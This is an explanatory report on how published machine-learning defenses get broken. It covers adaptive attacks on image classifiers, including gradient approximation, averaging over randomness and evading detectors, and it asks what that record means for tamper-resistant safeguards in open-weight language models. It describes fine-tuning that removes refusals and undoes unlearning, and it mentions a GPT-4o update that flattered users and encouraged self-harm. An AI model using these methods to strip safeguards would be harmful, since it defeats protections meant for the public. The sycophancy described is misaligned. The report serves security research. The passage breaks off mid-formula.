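# How often published machine-learning defenses are later broken, and what that implies for tamper-resistant model weights

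## What a defense, an adaptive attack and a weight holder are

In machine-learning security, a defense is a change to a model, or to the software around it, meant to keep the system working properly when someone tries to make it fail. Researchers have published defenses for image classifiers, for the privacy of training data and, more recently, for language models. Other researchers then attack these defenses, often successfully. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing one large family of defenses, states that most papers proposing defenses of this kind soon turn out to be wrong.

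That record now matters to developers who let anyone download their AI models and want to build in safeguards that survive whatever the downloaders do next. Nobody can repair such a safeguard once the files are out, so it matters a good deal whether it will be broken as earlier defenses were.

### Adversarial examples

Much of the record comes from image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label. The program receives a picture *x* as a list of numbers, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). A color image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size in the widely used CIFAR-10 test collection, has 3,072 of these numbers. An adversarial example is a picture *x′* that differs very little from *x* but gets a wrong label.

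Researchers define "very little" with a number, ε (epsilon). Under the most common rule, an attacker may change each number in the list by at most ε. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked most of the CIFAR-10 defenses they tested with ε set at 0.031, or about 8 steps on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital image, a change that leaves the cat looking the same to a person.

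A toy classifier shows how such a small change can matter. Suppose a program multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers by a fixed weight, adds up the products, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. Each weight is 0.05 in size, some positive and some negative, and a certain photo of a cat scores +2. Now someone lowers every number that has a positive weight by 0.031 and raises every number that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only about 0.0016, but together they lower it by 0.031 × 0.05 × 3,072, or about 4.8. The photo now scores −2.8, and the program answers "dog". Random noise of the same size would typically move the total by less than 0.1 because the changes would mostly cancel out, so a classifier can be reliable under random noise and still be vulnerable to an attacker.

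Real classifiers are not single weighted sums, so the attacker has to compute the right direction. The tool for this is the loss, *L(x, y)*, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the correct label *y*. The gradient of the loss tells the attacker, for every number in the picture, whether raising or lowering it would make the loss grow. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for a repeated version of this step as the standard test:

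$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\big)$$

The attacker starts at the original picture or at a random point near it, computes the gradient, and moves every number by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection, Proj, then moves any number that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. The attacker repeats these steps; Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 rounds. The method is called projected gradient descent. Raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.

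Mądry and colleagues ran this attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

The usual score for a defended classifier is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under attack. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% for their CIFAR-10 network against their strongest attack, under which an ordinary network scores close to zero. For language models, the usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behavior the defense should prevent.

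Robust accuracy should measure how a model performs on the worst picture any attacker could find. Carlini and colleagues explain that researchers usually can't compute this worst case exactly, so they estimate it by running the attacks they have. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack can lower but no later experiment can raise for the same model and the same limits.

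### Threat models and adaptive attacks

Any claim that a defense works needs a threat model, which is a stated set of limits on what the attacker knows, what they may change and what resources they can use. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In the cat example, the goal is to produce any wrong label, and the capability is changing each number by at most ε. The knowledge is usually white-box access, which includes the full network, its weights and the details of the defense.

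The reason for giving attackers white-box access comes from cryptography, where designers assume that the attacker knows the method and keep only a key secret. Carlini and colleagues also let a defender keep a secret, if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn fresh at every use qualify, but a single fixed random offset does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

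The threat model also protects defenders from unfair refutations. Suppose designers claim protection against changes up to a certain size on one measure of distance. An attacker who succeeds with changes that are small on a different measure has learned something useful about the system but has not broken the defense, because the designers never claimed protection against those changes. A study counts as a recheck if later researchers attack a published defense under its designers' own threat model.

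Within those limits, an attack can be static or adaptive. A static attack, such as a standard program run with its default settings, is fixed in advance and not fitted to the defense under test. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense. The attacker reads the paper and the code, asks why existing attacks fail, and builds one that overcomes the obstacle. Often the obstacle is superficial. For example, a defense may hide the gradient that the standard attack follows without removing the adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues put very little value on tests that use only static attacks, because those attacks were tuned against older defenses.

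In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of defense papers with an adaptive test rose from near zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They also found that many of these tests weren't really adaptive, because the defenders had reused an attack that broke another defense without adapting it to their own. They argued that adaptive attacks can't be automated. If they are right, a defense's record depends partly on whether a skilled person has spent enough time trying to break it.

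Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to demonstrate only one way around a defense, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. Ordinary testing does not remove this asymmetry. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure, but an attacker who looks for it may find it quickly.

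A working attack permanently establishes that a defense is broken, but a defense with no known break may be sound or may have been ignored. The share of defenses known to be broken in any given group can therefore only rise as people keep looking. Short of a mathematical proof, the best evidence for a defense is that competent people have tried to break it and failed.

### Models that anyone can download

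A language model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that determine what the model does. A company that offers a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, and users only send and receive text. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. A weight holder is anyone who has a copy of a model's weights.

Altering a model mostly means fine-tuning it, which is continuing its training on a comparatively small set of new examples. The mathematics resembles the attack on the cat photo, except that the gradient steps change the weights instead of the input, and they lower a loss instead of raising one. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and weight holders can use it to teach the model to comply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this as one of several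 ways to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, along with deleting the code that blocks harmful uses. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested leading methods for making a language model "unlearn" hazardous biology and found that 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning could undo them.

External filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs do not stop a weight holder, who can run the model without them. The remaining option is a weight-level defense, a safeguard trained into the parameters and meant to survive later changes to them. The measure of such a defense is its tamper resistance, which is how hard it is for a weight holder to undo the safeguard while keeping the model useful.

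Developers also cannot recall weights they have released. If a closed model proves dangerous, its provider can restrict access or shut it down, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out, but neither step affects copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, learned that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and restored the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

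The provider of a closed model can rely on defenses that last only a few months, provided it notices the attacks and ships replacements. A developer who releases weights cannot change the defense in the released copies, so every attack invented later can be tried against it. A safeguard's survival in the week of publication is therefore only weak evidence that it will hold in its third year.

### When a weight holder has succeeded

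For the cat photo, success is easy to recognize, because the label is wrong and the change is small. A weight holder's success has two parts. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *One Step to the Side*, write it as a pair of inequalities that must both hold for the altered weights θ:

$$L_h(\theta) \le \tau_h \quad \text{and} \quad L_c(\theta) \le \tau_c$$

Here *L_h* is the harmful-behavior loss, which is low when the model readily produces what the safeguard should suppress. *L_c* is the general-capability loss, which is low when the model remains coherent and competent at ordinary tasks. The evaluator picks the two thresholds, written as τ (tau). A weight holder who trains the refusals away but leaves the model incoherent meets the first condition, fails the second, and gains nothing useful. A defender can therefore succeed either by preventing the weight holder from obtaining harmful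 behavior or by ensuring that the model loses its general capability if they do.

The second inequality limits the attacker much as ε does for images. If an attacker could change a picture without limit, they could paste in a dog. Similarly, an attacker allowed to ruin the model could make it produce any alarming text. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for tampering, imposes the condition because some attacked models otherwise scored as harmful even though they had lost much of their ability to help anyone do harm. Evaluators differ on how much capability the model must keep. *TamperBench* requires general capabilities to be largely intact, whereas *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) requires the altered model to match or beat the original on harmless benchmarks. Under the stricter rule, an attack that slightly lowers those scores counts as a failure, even if the weight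 holder is willing to accept the loss.

Limits on the attacker's budget matter just as much. Huang and colleagues test their defense against someone with one 80-gigabyte graphics processor and roughly 100 harmful examples. They exclude attackers who delete or bypass the protected component, arguing that this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning, and they assume that the provider has locked the component by other means, such as encryption. The holder of a fully open model faces no such lock. If he cut the component out, he would get what he wanted without disproving their stated claim.

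Some limit of this kind seems unavoidable, though. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make doing so laborious. *DETER* (2026), which proposes suppressing a subject during a model's original training, likewise aims to make the subject harder to relearn. This shifts attention to recovery cost, which is the training steps, data, compute or money needed to restore a suppressed capability. For instance, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, count the weight updates until the harmful-task loss falls below a threshold.

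### Base rates and reference classes

In this report, a base rate is the share of a defined group of defenses that were later broken. A reference class is the group of past cases that a forecaster uses to predict a new one. If researchers broke eight of the last ten defenses of some kind, a forecaster who knows nothing else about the eleventh has reason to put its chance of being broken at around 80%. Nearly all the difficulty is in deciding what counts as broken and which defenses belong in the group.

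In this report, a defense is broken if an attack within its claimed threat model reduces protection to about the level of an undefended system. It is weakened if such an attack reduces protection clearly below the published claim, but not to the undefended level. For example, suppose a classifier defense has a published robust accuracy of 60%, and an undefended network scores 0%. An attack that lowers accuracy to 2% breaks the defense, and one that lowers it to 40% weakens it. For a weight-level defense, the undefended baseline is what the same fine-tuning would achieve on a model that never had the safeguard.

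The totals depend on whether partial circumvention counts. Athalye and colleagues report that they circumvented six of nine defenses completely and one partially, which is 67% if only complete circumvention counts and 78% if partial circumvention does too. Someone who chose the definition after seeing these figures could bias the result in either direction. Tramèr and colleagues aimed to show that the original tests had overstated the protection, not to reduce every defense's accuracy to zero, so "circumvented" in their paper covers both defenses that are somewhat weaker than claimed and defenses that give no protection. They add that most of the defenses they tested did fall to the accuracy of a baseline model.

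Choosing which group of defenses to count is harder, and no definition settles it. Rechecking every eligible paper from one conference gives a rate for that conference. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked defenses that each illustrated a different idea, so their sample helps explain how defenses fail but is poorly suited to estimating how often. The attackers also differ. An image attacker may only change an input slightly, while a weight holder may change the model itself, which should raise the expected break rate. But the weight holder has to pay for training and must end up with a model that still works, which should lower it. The question is whether the defenses that researchers have already rechecked are a fair reference class for weight-level defenses in open-weight models and, if they are, what base rate they supply.

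## The 2018 recheck of nine conference defenses

In early 2018, Athalye and colleagues attacked most of the defenses against adversarial examples that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, had just accepted. They tested all nine whose designers claimed, without a mathematical proof, robustness to attackers who can see inside the network (white-box robustness). They left out two defenses with proofs and one whose designers claimed protection only against attackers without that access.

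These nine defenses are the best sample in the literature for estimating how often published defenses are broken, mainly because the attackers didn't choose them. ICLR's reviewers had accepted the papers on merit, and the attackers decided which to include based on what each paper claimed, not on whether its defense looked breakable. Tramèr and colleagues hand-picked their sample, so it lacks this advantage.

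Sources differ slightly on the size of the sample. The nine defenses and three exclusions add up to 12, but the slides for a talk by Athalye and colleagues give a total of 13 defense papers at the conference. One version of the paper includes only eight eligible defenses, without the one by Na and colleagues that the attackers could not weaken. Six complete breaks are 75% of eight and 67% of nine.

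Nine defenses is also a small sample. Even if they were independent, six breaks would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 93% for the underlying break rate. They weren't independent, because seven of the nine shared one flaw.

### How quickly the attack came

ICLR set its submission deadline for October 27, 2017, announced its decisions on January 29, 2018, and met from April 30 to May 3. According to a news report carried by Zeus News, Anish Athalye, then a first-year graduate student at MIT, put up a web page three days after the decisions, claiming to have broken the defenses in seven of the new papers, including work from Google, Amazon and Stanford. The attacks therefore became public about 14 weeks after the submission deadline and three months before the conference.

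Three days probably overstates the attackers' speed. According to ICLR's *Open Review FAQ* for the previous year's conference, anyone can read a paper as soon as its authors upload it. If the same rule applied to the 2018 conference, the attackers could have started work the previous autumn. Athalye and colleagues presented the finished paper in July 2018 at ICML, another leading conference, and won a best paper award.

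### Obfuscated gradients

The standard attack follows the gradient, so it fails when the gradient is missing, wrong or very noisy, even if adversarial examples still exist. Researchers already called this problem gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for defenses whose design necessarily causes it, and they found three forms.

Shattered gradients come from a step in the defense that has no usable slope. Buckman and colleagues' thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged. Guo and colleagues cleaned up pictures before classifying them, using JPEG compression, coarser brightness levels, or "quilting", which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. Ma and colleagues proposed a detector that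 measures how far a picture lies from its nearest neighbors inside the network. Its gradient is misleading because the set of nearest neighbors changes as the picture changes.

Stochastic gradients come from defenses that randomize the network or its input. Stochastic activation pruning, by Dhillon and colleagues, switches off some of the network's units at random each time the network runs. Xie and colleagues randomly resized each picture and padded it with a border of random width. In both cases the attacker computes a gradient for one random draw, but the classifier then uses another.

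Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long calculations. PixelDefend (Song and colleagues) and Defense-GAN (Samangouei and colleagues) both use a generative model, a program that has learned what normal pictures look like, to redraw the input before classifying it. The redrawing takes many steps, and each one multiplies the gradient by some factor. If each of 50 steps halves the gradient, about one part in a million billion of it is left.

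### Attacking a rounding defense by hand

The attack on shattered gradients is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose a defense applies a function *g* that rounds every brightness value in a picture *x* to the nearest tenth before the classifier sees it. If *f* is the classifier's score, the defended system computes *f(g(x))*. Suppose also that the picture has only two values, *x* = (0.57, 0.43). The classifier's score is the first value it receives minus the second, minus another 0.1, and it answers "cat" if the score is above zero.

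Rounding gives (0.6, 0.4), so the score is 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1 and the answer is "cat". The attacker then computes how much a tiny change in the first value would change the score. The result is zero, because 0.569 and 0.571 also round to 0.6. The same is true for the second value, so the standard attack has no direction to follow and leaves both values unchanged.

By the chain rule, the gradient of *f(g(x))* is the slope of *g* multiplied by the gradient of *f* at the rounded picture. Only the slope of *g* is useless here. But rounding barely changes the picture, so *g(x)* is close to *x*, and a function that returns its input unchanged has a slope of exactly 1. The attacker therefore uses 1 in place of the true slope:

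$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

In the example the right-hand side is (1, −1), so the attacker should lower the first value and raise the second. With steps of 0.01, the picture first moves to (0.56, 0.44). That still rounds to (0.6, 0.4), so the score stays at 0.1, but the substitute gradient points the same way as before and the attacker continues in that direction. After three steps the picture is (0.54, 0.46), which rounds to (0.5, 0.5). The score is now −0.1 and the answer is "dog". Each value has moved by 0.03, just inside the limit of 0.031 that the attackers used for most of the defenses.

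Athalye and colleagues called this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The attacker makes the substitution only in the backward pass, which computes gradients. The forward pass, which computes the score, still runs the real defense. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives code that applies the technique to JPEG compression, with a backward pass that is a single line returning the incoming gradient unchanged.

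Thermometer encoding turns a number into a row of digits, so *g(x)* looks nothing like *x* and approximating its slope as 1 makes no sense. The attackers instead substituted a smooth function that resembles the encoding, again only in the backward pass. When they used a substitute in both passes, the attack on thermometer encoding became many times less effective and the attack on PixelDefend failed completely.

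To break a defense that uses randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws and follows the average, a method called Expectation over Transformation. Ten draws per step were enough to break stochastic activation pruning. Xie and colleagues had dismissed as "computationally impossible" an attack over a much larger set of random patterns than they tested. Averaging made such an attack possible and reduced their classifier's accuracy to zero.

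### Results for the nine defenses

The attackers used the full test sets of CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, they used 1,000 random pictures and tried to produce a specific wrong label for each, which is harder than producing any wrong label. The published claims below come from their paper and from RobustML, a catalog of open-source defenses that they pointed to in their talk.

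| Defense | Dataset | Limit in the recheck | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy after the recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (Buckman) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Neighbor-distance detector (Ma) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | none stated | 5% |
| Input transformations (Guo) | ImageNet | 0.005 (average) | over 60% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning (Dhillon) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 51% at 0.016 | 0% |
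| Random resizing and padding (Xie) | ImageNet | 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (Song) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (Samangouei) | MNIST | 0.005 (average) | over 95% | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training (Na) | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

The two limits marked "average" cap the root-mean-square change over the whole picture, and the others cap the change to each brightness value. The first six defenses count as broken because their accuracy ended at 9% or less, about what an undefended network would score. Defense-GAN counts as weakened.

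The attackers obtained the 0% for stochastic activation pruning at twice the limit that RobustML lists for the designers' claim. At roughly the claimed limit, the same attack left 9%, which is a fairer figure and still far below 51%.

Four of the papers (Buckman, Guo, Xie and Song) also proposed combining their defense with adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked pictures, but the table gives results for each defense alone. RobustML lists higher claims for Xie (86%) and Song (70%), probably because it records the best variant in each paper.

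Thermometer encoding was combined with adversarial training, and its designers claimed about 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure with the designers' own attack, but their new attack cut it to 30%, which weakened the combined defense without fully breaking it. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the network worse. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the designers training the network against too weak an attack. PixelDefend added nothing to adversarial training.

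Athalye and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that they did not usually test such combinations. The zeros for Guo and Xie therefore show that each team's new component gives no protection by itself, but they do not measure the strongest version either team proposed.

Defense-GAN's 55% accuracy depends on the defense working imperfectly. It replaces each picture with the closest one its generator can produce, on the assumption that the generator cannot produce adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues tested this assumption by searching only among pictures the generator can produce. They found adversarial examples every time, and these needed only about 1.46 times as much distortion as on an undefended classifier. If the defense worked exactly as designed, it would leave those pictures unchanged, and the classifier would misclassify them.

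In practice the defense only approximates the closest picture. It searches by gradient descent and lands slightly off, which ruins the carefully constructed example. The attackers then attacked the real system using a substitute gradient and succeeded on 45% of pictures, while the defense held on the other 55%. The idea behind the defense had failed completely, but the imprecise search gave some protection that the attackers could not remove.

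A much cruder attack defeated the detector. Its designers had tried an adaptive attack to fool the network and the detector together, but it never succeeded. The attackers ignored the detector and generated examples that the network misclassified with high confidence. At a perturbation limit of 0.015, these examples reduced the network's accuracy to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unmodified images.

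Two defenses held, both based on adversarial training, which does not depend on hiding the gradient. The attackers could not push the accuracy of the network by Mądry and colleagues below its published figure. Na and colleagues used a variant that also keeps the network's outputs for a clean picture and its attacked copy close together. Their network kept only 15% accuracy under attack, but they had tested it with a strong attack and claimed only 16%. With the same limit on changes to the picture, the network by Mądry and colleagues keeps over 70%.

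### Replies from the designers, and a correction

To make sure they were attacking the defenses as designed, Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the original claims using the designers' weaker attacks, and they showed the designers their results. Two of the replies appear in the paper's footnotes. Guo and colleagues pointed out that their quilting defense might be stronger against an attacker who does not know exactly how the quilting works, which is a narrower threat model than the white-box one.

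Ma and colleagues replied that they had never intended their detector as a defense. This is a reasonable objection to counting it, although they had argued that the detector was hard to evade. Excluding it leaves five complete breaks among eight defenses, or 63%.

The most consequential reply came in October 2020, when Carlini and one of the designers of stochastic activation pruning published *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*. Only four of the nine teams had released complete code when Athalye and colleagues wrote their paper, so the attackers had to rebuild the other defenses themselves. Carlini and his coauthor had found a mistake in the rebuilt version of stochastic activation pruning that made it artificially weak, and the 2018 attack does not work against a correct version.

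A modified attack does break the defense, reducing its accuracy to 0.1%, so the count of six is still correct. But the published evidence for one of the six was wrong for more than two and a half years. Anyone who had caught the mistake in 2019 would have had to count that defense as unbroken until somebody found the new attack. The same risk arises whenever a recheck tests a rebuilt version of a defense. The attack on PixelDefend also replaced the original generative model with a related one, because a trained copy of the related model was available.

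### The warning signs

The designers had put real work into testing. Athalye and colleagues estimate that evaluation took up about half the space in most of these papers. What was usually missing was a serious attempt to build an attack against the specific defense. To help others notice hidden gradients, the attackers described five symptoms:

1. A single large step along the gradient works better than many small ones. Many steps should always do at least as well, so the longer attack has probably got stuck.
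2. Attackers who cannot see inside the network do better than attackers who can. Extra information should never hurt.
3. An attack with no limit on how far it may change the picture still fails sometimes. It should always succeed, since it could turn the cat into a dog.
4. Random guessing within the limit finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
5. Raising the limit does not raise the attack's success rate.

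Some of these symptoms were already visible in the designers' own results, so a reviewer who knew the list could have questioned three of the papers without running any code. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training scored 80% against its designers' white-box attack but only 67% against adversarial examples made for a different network, which is the second symptom. In tests by Defense-GAN's designers, an attack with no limit on distortion fooled their strongest model less than 5% of the time. The detector's designers reported a success rate of zero for an unlimited attack.

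Athalye and colleagues wrote that every gradient-masking defense they knew of showed at least one symptom, but warned that their list of symptoms might be incomplete. Other researchers still began to treat the absence of these symptoms as proof that a defense did not rely on gradient masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that used the list this way and presents a counterexample.

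Popovic and colleagues' counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection, a 2019 defense that adds random noise inside a network and learns during training how much to add. Its designers had run the checklist and found none of the five symptoms. Popovic and colleagues used adversarial training on networks with and without the noise, using 100 classes of ImageNet pictures. Under a ten-step gradient attack that could change each brightness value by at most 4/255, the network without noise was 50.9% accurate and one version with noise was 60.6% accurate, an apparent gain of almost ten points.

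Then they averaged the gradient over 25 random draws at each step, a method that had worked against random defenses in 2018. Accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise. All 16 noisy networks they tested with the averaged ten-step attack, including six built on a different architecture, also did worse than the same networks without noise. The remaining accuracy came from the adversarial training, and the noise only made the adversarial examples harder to find.

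A symptom on the list is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, but the absence of symptoms is only weak evidence that a defense works. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an averaged-gradient attack to the checklist, but caution that even this attack may not catch every case.

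## Three hand-picked sets: detectors in 2017, thirteen defenses in 2020, language-model defenses in 2025

Athalye and colleagues tested every eligible defense from one conference. In three other studies, the attackers chose which defenses to test, designed an attack for each one, and got past all of them: ten detectors in 2017, thirteen defenses in 2020 and twelve language-model defenses in 2025. Because these sets were hand-picked, the totals are a poor guide to how often defenses fail, but they are good evidence about the tests that had convinced the designers their defenses worked.

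### Ten detectors

Early attempts to make networks label adversarial examples correctly had mostly failed, so some researchers tried to detect and reject the examples instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten of these detectors using MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The ten came from the first seven papers released on detection, so Carlini and Wagner had less choice of targets than the later attackers.

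The first attacker in the 2017 tests did not know the detector existed and ran a strong attack on the network it protected. The second knew everything about the detector, including its parameters. Detectors that only the second attacker beat also faced a third, who knew the type of detector but had to train a copy on different data.

The 2017 paper on detectors measured how much distortion the attacker needed, rather than fixing a limit ε and counting errors. It calculated distortion as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. On MNIST, fooling an undefended network took an average distortion of 2.05, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.07. A good detector should force the attacker to use so much distortion that a person can see the change.

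Three of the ten detectors use principal component analysis, which rewrites a picture as a weighted sum of standard patterns. The weights on the first patterns vary most across the training pictures, and the weights on the last ones hardly vary.

| Detector | What it checks | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse) | Whether a retrained network picks an added "adversarial" label | Caught 98.5% of the time on MNIST | Always succeeds, with 10% more distortion |
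| Second network (Gong) | The picture itself | Caught 98% of the time on MNIST | Always succeeds, with about 10% more distortion |
| Inner-layer network (Metzen) | Values inside the classifier | Caught 81% of the time, with 28% false alarms | Succeeds with 34% more distortion, still invisible |
| Input components (Hendrycks) | Weight on the last patterns | Caught on MNIST, missed on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds by leaving those patterns alone |
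| Reduced input (Bhagoji) | Only the first patterns, ignoring the rest | Not tested | Succeeds more easily than on an ordinary convolutional network |
| Inner-layer components (Li) | Patterns in the values inside the classifier | Over 90% false alarms | Already beaten |
| Batch comparison (Grosse) | Whether a whole set of pictures differs from a clean set | Missed, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures | Already beaten |
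| Density (Feinman) | Closeness to training pictures with the same label | Caught on MNIST, missed on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds on MNIST with 86% more distortion |
| Dropout (Feinman) | Whether the answer varies when units switch off at random | Caught 75% of the time on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds 98% of the time, with 80% more distortion on MNIST and five times as much on CIFAR-10 |
| Blur (Li) | The picture after averaging neighboring pixels | Stops 80% of low-confidence MNIST examples | Succeeds with no extra distortion |

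Carlini and Wagner found six of the ten detectors much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know about them. This was partly because the designers had tested them with weak attacks such as the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. Metzen's detector caught 99% of the examples from such simple attacks.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's input-components detector failed because it relied on a peculiarity of the MNIST dataset. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a black frame, so the border pixels of a clean picture are nearly always zero. An ordinary attack makes some of them slightly positive, and the detector was in effect using the last patterns to spot these pixels. CIFAR-10 pictures have no such frame, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial pictures in that dataset.

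To beat the second-network detector, they merged it with the classifier into one system that an existing attack could handle. The classifier gives each of the ten digits a score. Carlini and Wagner added an eleventh class, "adversarial", with the score

$$G(x)_{11} = (Z_D(x) + 1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

where *Z_F* holds the digit scores and *Z_D* is the detector's output, which is positive when it raises an alarm. Suppose the top digit scores 10. If the detector outputs 0.3, the eleventh class scores 13 and wins. If it outputs −0.2, the eleventh class scores 8 and loses. An attacker who makes the merged system answer "7" for a picture of a 3 has therefore fooled the classifier and evaded the detector at once.

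The same attack failed against the dropout detector, which still caught 60% of the examples. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to a term in their merged score that could vary by several orders of magnitude, so gradient descent could not balance it against the rest of the score. They then made several copies of the network, each with a different fixed set of units switched off, and searched for one image that fooled them all, which worked 98% of the time. Designers who had stopped at the first attempt could have truthfully reported that their detector caught most adaptive attacks.

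Dropout was the only detector that Carlini and Wagner considered "not completely broken", so the tally is nine broken and one weakened. They had to rebuild seven of the ten because the designers had not released code. Rebuilt versions can contain errors, as was later found with stochastic activation pruning.

### Thirteen peer-reviewed defenses

Three years later, Tramèr and colleagues asked whether designers' better testing habits had produced better defenses. They chose only defenses peer-reviewed at one of three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS), and took only one when two shared an idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way. They reported every defense they had initially selected, so they did not drop any that resisted attack.

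All thirteen defenses performed worse than their published results. For three of them, Tramèr and colleagues do not repeat an original figure that can be compared with the final test.

| Defense | Test | Before | After the recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All (Xiao), with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50% accuracy | 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd (Roth), a detector | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
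| Generative classifier (Li) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Not given | 0% |
| Sparse Fourier transform (Bafna) | MNIST, number of pixels changed | Over 75% at 55 pixels | Median attack needs 14.8 pixels, against 15 with no defense |
| New training loss (Pang, 2020) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes (Verma) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity (Pang, 2019) | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
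| Mixed-precision ensemble (Sen) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% |
| Temporal dependency (Yang), a detector | Speech | Not given | Always fooled, with 12% more distortion |
| Mixup inference (Pang, 2020) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57% | 43.9%, against 42.5% without Mixup |
| ME-Net (Yang), with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (Yin) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55% | 37% |
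| Weakness into a Strength (Hu), a detector | CIFAR-10 | Not given | 0%, none detected |

Eleven of these count as broken, and the other two, ME-Net and asymmetrical adversarial training, count as weakened. Mixup counts as broken despite its 43.9% accuracy because nearly all of that accuracy came from the adversarially trained network underneath. ME-Net discards random pixels and reconstructs the picture, and a network trained on such reconstructions kept at least 10% accuracy even when the attackers removed the reconstruction step. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that the idea had some merit. They had not tried to reduce every defense's accuracy to zero, so a stronger attack might lower the remaining accuracies further.

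#### A detector that adds noise

Roth and colleagues' detector, The Odds are Odd, assumes that noise disturbs adversarial examples more than ordinary pictures. Suppose the network scores an ordinary cat photo 8 for "cat" and 5 for "dog", a lead of 3. With random noise added, the lead averages 2.8, a drop of 0.2. The detector rejects any picture whose lead drops by more than a threshold, say 1.

Standard attacks trigger this detector in two ways. Projected gradient descent keeps altering the picture after the label has changed, and may end with a cat photo on which "dog" leads by 25. If noise cuts that lead to 15, the loss is 10 and the detector rejects the picture. Other attacks look for the smallest possible change and stop when "dog" is ahead by only 0.1. Noise then often changes the label back, so that "cat" leads by 2 on average. The loss is 2.1, and the detector rejects this picture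 too.

In symbols, if *y* is the label the network gives, *i* is any other label and *z* holds the scores, the detector computes

$$\bar{\Delta}_{y,i}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z(x+\delta)_i - z(x+\delta)_y\big] + \big(z(x)_y - z(x)_i\big)$$

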